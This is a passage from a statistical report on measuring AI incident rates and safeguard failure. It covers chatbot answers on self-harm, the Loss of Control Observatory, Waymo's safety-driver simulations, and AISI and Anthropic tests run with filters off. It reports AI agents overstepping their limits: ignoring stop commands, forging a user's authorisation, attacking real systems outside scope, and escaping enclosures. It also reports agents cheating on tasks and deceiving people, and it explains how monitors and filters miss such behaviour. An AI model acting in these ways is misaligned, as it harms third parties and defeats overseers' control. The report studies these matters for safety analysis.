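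The result depends on OpenAI's data more than the table suggests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by exposure largely cancels any error in the number of users and leaves only OpenAI's shares. OpenAI measured those shares on deliberately difficult conversations, and the researchers applied them to every company's chatbots. If other companies improved less, harm per conversation fell by less than estimated. The researchers also counted bad answers as harm, and bad answers are far more common than injuries.

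To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They report a weight of 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". With those inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulations and rises in about 14%. The method counts the difference, a little under 70%, as the total classifiable weight and the rest as unclassifiable. This is cautious, but a reader could easily mistake the 58.6% for the probability that chatbots became safer.

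Under the researchers' assumptions, roughly four-fifths of 2025's bad answers came before August, and the weekly number was falling fast by autumn. Annual totals also don't show this decline, so someone who saw only those totals would think the problem was still growing.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Many failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, never make the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, set up the Loss of Control Observatory to find them, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts with screenshots or links that show an AI system misbehaving.

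Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, report on posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. The search went through four stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and had an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
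| Posts that a language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a second model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The incidents include an agent that deleted hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop, and another that wrote itself a fake message from the user authorising it to publish a website. Most of the harm was limited or reversible. The researchers accept that many cases may be ordinary errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction.

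The total also depends on the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. To check the model's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The model agreed with the experts' consensus about as well as the experts agreed with each other, which suggests that the scores are fairly consistent but doesn't confirm that the posts were genuine.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Meanwhile, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI doesn't easily explain the whole increase in incidents. But several popular agents came out during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use, or a change in what users report, could also explain it. If three times as many people were using agents by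 March, little of the increase might remain unexplained.

Later figures are harder to compare. Eastern Eye reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. That implies roughly 150 to 160 in June, about half the number in the month to 12 March. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) says that, according to the think tank, the latest two months set records. On the original count, that can't be true unless the July total was above 319. The Observatory may have changed its method or revised its earlier figures, so it would be unwise to treat all of these numbers as one series.

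### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a rate of misbehaviour

The 183,420 posts are ones that a language model had already picked out because they seemed to show AI misbehaving. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but that isn't the share of conversations in which AI systems misbehave, because the posts aren't a sample of conversations. The figure would be 0.02% if the denominator were all the posts that matched the search terms, and a different list of search terms would change it again, even if AI systems behaved the same.

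People don't post screenshots of agents that follow instructions, so both denominators leave out ordinary conversations. Calculating a rate of misbehavior would require the total number of interactions in which an AI system could have misbehaved, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't provide.

The same 698 incidents could reflect very different incident rates, depending on how many agent sessions people ran in those five months and what share of incidents ended up in the Observatory's data. Suppose, using invented figures, that people ran 100 million sessions and one incident in 100 ended up in the data. There would have been 69,800 incidents, or about 7 per 10,000 sessions. If people ran 10 billion sessions and one incident in ten ended up in the data, the rate would be about 7 per 10 million sessions, a thousand times lower.

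The ratio measures only the share of suspicious posts that contained good evidence, which rose from 0.2% to 0.6% between the first and last months.

### What the entries leave out about safeguards

To estimate a rate without safeguards from any of these counts, an analyst would need to know which safeguards were active and how often they fail. The OECD's search form has fields for the country, the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the system's autonomy. The autonomy field distinguishes systems whose actions need human approval from those that act alone. The form has no field for whether the system had content filters, what permissions its owner had given it, or whether anybody was monitoring it. The news articles sometimes include these details, but nobody has coded them for every case.

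The Observatory's screenshots are better in this respect because some of them show a safeguard failing. In one, an agent that was only supposed to make plans started a second agent with permission to change files. In another, an agent got around a block on deleting files. Each shows a demand on which a named safeguard failed, information that most incident records lack.

These counts still don't give a failure probability because they leave out the demands that the safeguard stopped, as the invented sites' five entries did. The companies that make the agents may log the blocked attempts, but users on X rarely see them.

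Occasionally an entry shows a safeguard that worked. The Observatory's highest-scoring incident involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. A volunteer who maintains the software reviewed the change and rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Without that post, there would have been no incident to record.

Safeguards that limit harm are just as hard to see. Some of the agents that deleted databases caused little lasting damage because the owners had backups. An analyst who counted only permanent losses would be measuring both how agents behave and how well people back up their data.

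### Bounds for unreported cases

A database can sometimes put a floor under the true amount of harm, since the number of cases can't be lower than the number of genuine ones it contains. Mengesha and colleagues therefore discard any simulated total below the recorded one. This has almost no effect for self-harm, because even a floor of 110,025 is far below the main estimate for 2025 of 4 million conversations, with a range of 2 to 8 million. Better records would raise the floor closer to the estimate and give it more effect.

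A count is a valid lower bound only if every case in it is real, distinct and within the definition. The figure of 110,025 does not meet this condition, because most of it comes from a language model's reading of two stories that reported other people's estimates. The six individual cases give a safer lower bound, though some rest on allegations that no court has decided.

An upper bound on the true number of cases requires an assumption about how many go unrecorded. If at least one case in 20 is recorded, the true number is at most 20 times the recorded number, apart from chance variation. Without an assumed minimum recording probability, the only upper bound is the total exposure.

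Estimates of the number of investment scam victims depend heavily on this assumption. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated images and voices. Surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a consumer body, and on that basis Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were about 1.24 million victims. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover fraud in general, and people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose $50. If 20% complained, there would be 310,000 victims.

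It is also unclear how many of these scams used AI. Only about 4,400 complaints about investment fraud in 2025 mentioned it. Dividing that number by the same 4.8% gives roughly 90,000 victims, about a fourteenth of the larger estimate. This estimate is probably too low, because many victims wouldn't know that a face or voice was fake. The larger estimate is probably too high, because not every scam of that type uses AI.

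Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has 40 cases, another has 30, and 20 appear on both, the second list contains half of the cases on the first. If it also contains half of all cases, there are about 60 in total. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on much the same news, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. Cases that never reached the news would be missing from both.

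### Can a trend be right when the level is wrong?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database captures 2% of incidents every year, then when entries double, incidents have doubled, even if nobody knows the capture rate. This argument is correct and is a good reason to prefer a trend from one consistent source to a total from any source.

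The recording probability is unlikely to be stable. Public interest in AI has grown, the databases' contributors change, and the news that reaches them depends on what editors think readers want. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul* notes that the Observatory's July figures came out amid growing worry about how AI models had behaved in tests that summer. If that worry made users twice as likely to post a screenshot, the number of recorded incidents would double even if the agents behaved no differently. According to InternetUA, the Observatory warns that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to speak openly about problems.

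A 4.9-fold increase in recorded incidents in five months is hard to attribute to changes in reporting alone, since users would have had to become nearly five times as likely to post good evidence. A 20% increase in a year could easily come from such changes. But even a large increase may reflect wider use, so it can show that there are more incidents without showing that each use has become more dangerous.

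Safeguards also change, which affects what a trend means even when the records are perfect. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 243 million Americans used a chatbot each week by December 2025, which implies roughly 365,000 conversations a week about suicide or self-harm. If 8% of those conversations included a bad answer, there would be about 29,000 bad answers a week. If the companies returned to their early 2025 models, with bad answers in 60% of conversations, there would be about 219,000.

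The falling trend therefore describes the mitigated rate. An analyst who extended it to a new chatbot without the newer models' safeguards would underestimate how often that chatbot gives bad answers by a factor of seven or eight, and perhaps more, because the older models presumably had some safeguards too.

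## What happens when a safeguard is removed: driverless cars and AI tests

People can test an estimate of the rate of harm without a safeguard by removing the safeguard and counting incidents. At the invented sites, the rate without the human check should be 0.005 per site-year if the two safeguards fail independently, and 0.002 if their failures overlap as in the earlier example. Over 2,000 site-years without the check, the operators would expect about ten incidents in the first case and four in the second. That difference is usually enough to tell the two cases apart, and the test doesn't require knowing how often either safeguard fails.

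Testing a system without its safeguard may hurt someone, so people look for safer versions of the test. A car company can let a safety driver prevent a crash and then simulate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. An AI tester can switch off a model's filters and give it a task in a controlled setting.

### The crashes that safety drivers prevented

Before Waymo ran taxis without drivers, it tested its cars with a trained employee in the driver's seat who watched the road and could take over at any moment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by Waymo employees, examines 6.1 million miles that the cars drove this way around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. It also covers 65,000 miles that they drove there without a safety driver between January 2019 and September 2020.

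They counted every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. For each occasion when a safety driver took over, they estimated what would have happened otherwise:

1. Start from the car's position, speed and sensor readings at the moment of the takeover, and let the same version of the software keep driving in a simulation.
2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
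3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.
4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

The cars had 20 actual contacts. In another 27 cases, the driver took over, but the car had a contact when simulated without the takeover, for a total of 47. Schwall and colleagues report these as 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones because they counted two of the 20 as simulated. In those two, the simulated collision without the takeover was worse than the actual one.

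Excluding one contact that happened with nobody at the wheel, the supervised cars had 19 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 3.1 per million. Without the safety drivers, they would have had 46, or 7.5 per million, so the unmitigated rate is about 2.4 times the mitigated one. With so few events, chance alone could put this ratio anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. That range is still far narrower than the 40-fold range from the guessed failure probabilities at the invented sites.

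The ratio is larger for serious contacts. Two of the supervised contacts set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and the simulation added five more, so safety drivers seem to have prevented most of the worst collisions.

They were also much better at preventing some kinds of contact than others.

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 14 | 2 |
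| Vehicles cross or turn into each other's path | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other, such as reversing or a cyclist touching a stationary car | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The Waymo was the car in front in 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, and a safety driver can do little about a car that runs into the back of a stationary Waymo. But safety drivers prevented at least 12 of the 15 contacts between crossing or turning vehicles, even if both reclassified contacts were of this kind. Someone who saw only the contacts that actually happened would conclude that Waymo's main problem was being hit from behind.

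So a single correction factor would be misleading. The 2.4 is an average over the mix of dangers on Phoenix roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour. In a place with more awkward junctions, safety drivers would prevent a larger share of contacts, and removing them would have a larger effect.

The factor also depends on who the safety drivers were. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, banned them from using hand-held phones and monitored them for drowsiness. They didn't have to steer or navigate, so they could give the road their full attention. An ordinary owner supervising the same car would probably miss more of the demands.

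### How far to trust the simulation

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can't establish what would have happened. Some of the simulated collisions might not have occurred, because the other driver might have reacted sooner than in the model, and some takeovers that looked harmless in simulation might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. The model gives one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues suggest that a better method would give each takeover a probability of contact.

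Some results also depend on a judgement about how one person would have behaved. In the only head-on case, a car was coming towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road late at night. The researchers judged that its driver was badly impaired or tired, so they assumed the driver wouldn't swerve. In the simulation, the Waymo had stopped by the time the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour.

Missed collisions could affect the estimated rate more than false ones. The simulation found no contact after more than 99.9% of takeovers, so the 27 simulated contacts imply over 27,000 takeovers. If it missed a contact after one in every thousand takeovers, safety drivers prevented at least 27 more contacts than the study counted. The contact rate without safety drivers would then be about 12 per million miles instead of 7.5. Checking for an error rate that small would require simulating a great many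 observed collisions from a few seconds before they happened.

The simulation also stops at the first impact, so it leaves out any second collision that the first one causes. Schwall and colleagues say this rarely matters, because in police data for similar roads, 99% of collisions between vehicles have no second impact more severe than the first.

Waymo ran the simulations with the software that each car was using at the time. Newer software would have had fewer collisions, but Waymo had improved it partly by studying these same takeovers, so testing it on them would have made it look safer than it was. The results therefore describe the cars as they were in 2019.

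The 65,000 driverless miles were a real test of removing the safeguard, but a very small one. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, we would expect about half a contact in that distance. There was one, when another car hit the Waymo from behind. One contact is consistent with any rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles, so it barely tests the simulation. Schwall and colleagues also extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include this collision. That was transparent, but it raises the driverless rate.

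The study supports only an upper bound on the rate of severe injuries. None of the 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles was likely to cause a severe injury, so the rule of three puts the rate below about one per two million miles. Schwall and colleagues say this is too few miles to draw meaningful conclusions about such crashes.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo has since driven much further without safety drivers, reaching 170.7 million miles by December 2025 according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The paper also summarises comparisons with human drivers. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 55% fewer crashes reported to the police and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Over 25.3 million miles, a study of insurance claims found 88% fewer property damage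 claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

These comparisons depend on how many human crashes go unrecorded. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that people don't report 60% of crashes that damage only property. If so, there are 2.5 times as many of these crashes as police records show. A company that has to report its collisions will miss far fewer. Kusano and colleagues corrected the human figures for underreporting, so part of their 55% figure comes from that correction. Injury crashes are less likely to go unreported, so the 80% figure is easier to believe.

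The 2020 study can't be checked directly against these figures because it didn't forecast police-reported crashes, and its 47 contacts include touches at walking pace that nobody would report. A fair test would count every contact during driverless trips in the same part of Phoenix and compare the rate with 7.5 per million miles.

About 20% of human crashes on similar roads involved a car leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over. At that rate, about nine of Waymo's 47 contacts would have been of these types, but none were. Later results were roughly consistent with this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a comparison by crash type, over 56.7 million driverless miles, found significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes with injuries than human drivers have.

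The largest reduction in the same comparison was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the 2020 study, crossing and turning vehicles accounted for 32% of contacts, compared with 27% of human crashes, and for 11 of the 17 contacts with an appreciable chance of injury. Someone using the corrected record would therefore have expected intersections to remain a weak point.

An estimate based only on the 18 actual contacts, just one of which involved crossing or turning vehicles, would have been more accurate, but only by luck, because the safety drivers had kept the actual count low. The software may have improved at intersections after 2019, or the simulation may have assumed that other drivers would react worse than they really would, and these figures can't show which explanation is right.

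The later record doesn't test the correction itself in either case, because Waymo also revised the software and moved into new cities when it removed the safety drivers. It presumably removed the drivers first where it trusted the software most. Separating these effects would require comparing supervised and driverless cars running the same software on the same streets.

### An AI test with the filters off

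A developer can remove an AI system's safeguards far more easily than Waymo can remove a driver, and testers often ask for this to learn what a model can do at its most capable. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also funds the Loss of Control Observatory, ran a cyber security exercise in which seven models worked as agents, trying to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse.

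In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a volunteer maintainer rejected it.

AISI found no resulting harm, so these were near misses rather than incidents. The developers' filters were off, so they played no part in preventing harm. AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

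Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions, the 95% interval is about 4% to 14%. The same calculation works for each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.3–13% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–6% |
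| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

The overall 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. At these rates, about 26 of 122 runs of Mythos 5 would have included unauthorised action, compared with three or four of 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why 8% is not a rate for ordinary use

AISI had told the agents to attack something. Asking a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't create the same kind of demand, so the result covers a narrow class of tasks that few people set. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

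The runs also differed. In some, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could only succeed by going beyond the exercise. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

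The 4% to 14% interval assumes that the runs were independent, but some agents found and reused things that earlier agents had left online. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 41 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 20%.

The most important gap is that AISI did no matching runs with the filters on. Waymo's researchers had an estimate of what would have happened both with and without the safety driver. Without such a comparison, AISI's test can't show how much of the behaviour the filters would have stopped. AISI also did no matching runs without internet access.

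To convert the 8% into a rate for the public, an analyst would need to know how often users set tasks like this one, how often the agent has the same freedom to act, and how often the filters fail. If users set such a task in one session in 10,000, the agent always had the same freedom, and the filters failed one time in 20, there would be about four unauthorised actions per 10 million sessions. If users instead set such a task in one session in 100 and the filters failed half the time, there would be about 4,000. These frequencies are invented for illustration, because the test doesn't measure them.

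Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. But AISI says its staff had judged the same trade-off acceptable for earlier models and had not expected behaviour this severe. The test therefore corrected a prediction, although it can't be used to estimate a rate.

### Anthropic's search for similar cases

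That summer Anthropic searched its own records, reviewing roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July it announced three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection available. As in AISI's test, the models ran without the filters that protect the public versions.

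These cases were incidents under most definitions, because the models got into real systems. In one, the model downloaded and altered users' data.

The first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth case, from January, that nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs and tests unrelated to cyber security. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

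The search found all four, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it would catch others. A search that found only 47% of such cases would still find four out of four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were not a blind test.

The estimated rate also depends on the denominator. The four cases consist of seven runs, because one case includes four runs of the same test in which a model attacked the same company. The six runs behind the first three cases are about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search, while all seven are about one in 69 million of those in the second. The rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, mostly because the second search included a huge number of transcripts in which a model had no opportunity to do anything similar. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had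 an offensive task and a working internet connection that it was not supposed to have, but Anthropic doesn't give that number.

### Replaying the cases

Anthropic next tried two kinds of simulation. For the first, it took a real transcript, stopped it just before a harmful step, and let a model continue from there. This resembles Waymo's method, because everything up to that point happened and only what follows is simulated.

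It also let the researchers compare the same moment with and without a safeguard, which AISI's test could not do. Without a reminder about which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when they inserted the reminder immediately before the harmful step and 40% of the time when they inserted it three steps earlier, so the reminder's failure probability was 10% or 60% depending on timing. In the Claude Opus 4.7 case, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

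Newer models did not always do better in these replays. At the point chosen for the replay in the Mythos 5 case, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. But in a case involving an unreleased research model, Opus 5 nearly always continued. Anthropic cautions that a model continuing another model's work for a single step may behave differently from one that has done the whole task itself.

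In the second kind of simulation, another AI system created from scratch a cyber security exercise with a simulated internet, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

The two new models improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says. But three older models, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored between 21% and 27%, slightly lower than the new ones. Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than part of a steady decline in scores.

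The figures also change with the scenario. Anthropic built one in which a model could complete a coding task only by testing the limits of its enclosure. It based another on part of the attack that OpenAI's agents made earlier in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

| Model | Cyber security exercise | Leaving the enclosure | Hugging Face scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
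| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its enclosure more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try. The rate for Mythos 5.1 ranges from 0% to 33%, so no single number can be its rate without safeguards. In the Hugging Face scenario, only one model attacked, and it attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that model in a way that encourages cheating on tests.

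Anthropic gives good reasons not to treat these rates as forecasts. The AI system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks or ambiguous permissions arise in normal use. In every harmful run of the main exercise, the model had described some part of the situation as fake, which was correct because the exercise was a simulation. In a real setting it might have behaved better, or it might have wrongly described part of the situation as fake, as Mythos 5 did in the original case.

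Mythos 5's rate was 82% in Anthropic's simulation and 21% in AISI's runs on the real internet, so using either rate to predict the other would have produced a large error. The tests also set different tasks and counted somewhat different actions, so we can't tell how much of the fourfold gap is due to the simulation.

### Which safeguards would have stopped them

Anthropic also ran several of its current safeguards over the transcripts of the first three cases. This gives a direct estimate of how likely each safeguard is to fail.

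| Safeguard | Mythos 5 case | Research model case | Opus 4.7 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyber misuse | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Check on each proposed action | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

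Anthropic counts the check on each action as a success in two of three cases. It also says that newer monitors, which it built to detect attempts to leave an enclosure, catch this behaviour reliably. It did not run these tests on the fourth case.

With only three cases, a filter that missed 63% of attacks like these would still stop all three about one time in twenty. The result for the check on each action is even less informative. A check that failed 10% of the time would stop exactly two out of three about 24% of the time, and one that failed 80% of the time would do so about 10% of the time. Dividing a recorded rate by 10% instead of 80% gives an estimate of the risk without the safeguard that is eight times as high.

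The filters' perfect score is also partly due to the kind of task. They reacted near the start of each transcript, when they read instructions describing an offensive exercise, before the model had done anything wrong. When Anthropic showed them only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of the steps, including many that the model took before it reached the real internet. They were recognising cyber attacks in general, whether or not anyone had permitted them. That would protect the public from a user who asks for an attack, but it is little evidence that the filters would catch an agent that does damage during ordinary office work, where nothing looks like an attack.

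The filters were off because Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber security tests, since they would interrupt so much legitimate work. Even if a safeguard works in every recorded case, it gives no protection where people have to turn it off.

The action check failed mainly on the research model, and the transcript monitor failed mainly on Mythos 5, so each covered a case that the other missed. At the invented sites, by contrast, the failures overlapped. If the pattern here were typical, the two safeguards together would be much safer than either alone, but three cases are too few to establish that. The monitor works after the event, so in the case that the action check mostly let through, it could have limited the damage but not prevented it. All these figures come from Anthropic's assessment of its own products.

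### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

After July, AISI built a simulation based on what had happened, with no real systems involved, and used it to test OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in September. With the filters off again, Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

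GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rate of 6.3% is compatible with its rate of one run in 35 on the real internet, given the wide interval around the latter. There is no such check for Astra. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real and acted differently.

AISI also changed one safeguard at a time, at least in part. When it rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so the vague instructions in July can't fully explain that kind of behaviour. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did, but it could only get an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. The test doesn't show what it would have done if a person had refused.

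In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for portraying Astra as far better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol and leaving out independent findings that pointed the other way. The announcement and the findings could both be accurate, since a model can stay within its limits more often than another on most tasks and less often on this one. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

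AISI could write this test because it had learned from the July near misses what to look for. Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 gave it no warning of behaviour this serious, and the company says it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Switching off a safeguard reveals only the demands on it that arise in the test, and AISI considers it an urgent, open problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

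## How AI developers and reviewers argue from an operating record

Most use of a popular AI model happens outside tests, in a vast number of conversations, and nearly all of these have safeguards in place. Developers and their reviewers therefore also argue from the operating record, saying that people have used the model for some time and nothing terrible has happened.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) argues openly from an operating record. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, would act on its own in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code, or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk and rated it "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't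 been public for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities. METR had said this in the same words in its review of an earlier draft.

METR had reasons to want outside evidence. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's tests as artificial, which made good behaviour in them weaker evidence than it seemed. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Five at first said the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, or already could. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, leaving none of the 16 with that view, and METR wondered whether they had felt pressure to change.

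The two halves of METR's sentence aren't equally strong. Someone who finds a startling new ability in a public model has a strong reason to publish it, so a few weeks without such news is fair evidence that the ability isn't easy to find. A lack of reports is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model that tried it would presumably also try to hide it.

### The record of earlier models

A few weeks is a short record, and Anthropic also uses a longer one. The argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* goes roughly like this:

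1. People have used earlier Claude models widely, including for work where a lot was at stake.
2. If any of those models had consistently pursued harmful goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody has.
4. Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability, so it very probably has no such goals either.

Anthropic uses its earlier models as a reference class for a new one. It says the inference requires an earlier model that was trained similarly and is not dramatically less capable, and that people must have looked hard at how that model behaved. The argument is "not a fully general form of argument", according to the company, and can't show in advance that all future models will be safe.

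METR doubted the fourth step. It concluded from its own measurements and confidential information about the training that the two models might differ too much for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance.

Developers can also carry the same argument from one model to the next. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later Claude Mythos Preview, again has a section on experience with prior models. Small differences between successive models can add up to a large difference between the first and the last. Some single steps are also large. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases.

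### What a clean record is worth

The second step, that somebody would have seen warning signs, can be put into numbers. A clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have spoiled it. The usual measure is a *likelihood ratio*:

*likelihood ratio = chance of a clean record if the model is safe ÷ chance of a clean record if it is dangerous*

Suppose a dangerous model would make an average of five harmful attempts during the period, independently of one another, and a safe model would make none. If nothing stops the attempts and people notice all of them, the chance of a clean record from the dangerous model is e^(−5), or 0.7%. The likelihood ratio is then about 148, so a clean record is very strong evidence that the model is safe.

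Now suppose that only one attempt in ten becomes a known incident, perhaps because safeguards stop four in five and people recognise half of the rest. The average number of known incidents falls to 0.5, and the chance of a clean record rises to e^(−0.5), or 61%. The table shows how this affects the estimate of someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous. All the figures are invented.

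| Average attempts | Share that become known | Chance of a clean record if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 0.7% | 148 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 8% | 12 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 61% | 1.6 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 95% | 1.05 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 1 in 10 | 0.7% | 148 | 0.07% |

In the third row, the clean record lowers the person's estimate only from 10% to about 6%, partly because an attempt that a filter blocks doesn't become an incident. The better the safeguards, the weaker a lack of incidents is as evidence about the model alone, though it is still evidence about the model and its safeguards together.

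The attempts also have to happen during the period the record covers. METR's record covered about a month at most. A dangerous model that made five attempts a year would average about 0.4 a month, so a one-month record would contain no attempts 66% of the time, even if people noticed every attempt.

Nobody knows how many attempts at misbehaviour would be a sign that a model has dangerous goals. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how often a model would have to misbehave, or in what way. Without this information, nobody can say how surprising the observed behaviour would be from a dangerous model.

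METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked both models in the same way. It considered such cheating weak evidence that the model had some unwanted goals. These runs weren't major incidents, so a record that lists only major incidents omits them.

### Heavy use and logged attempts

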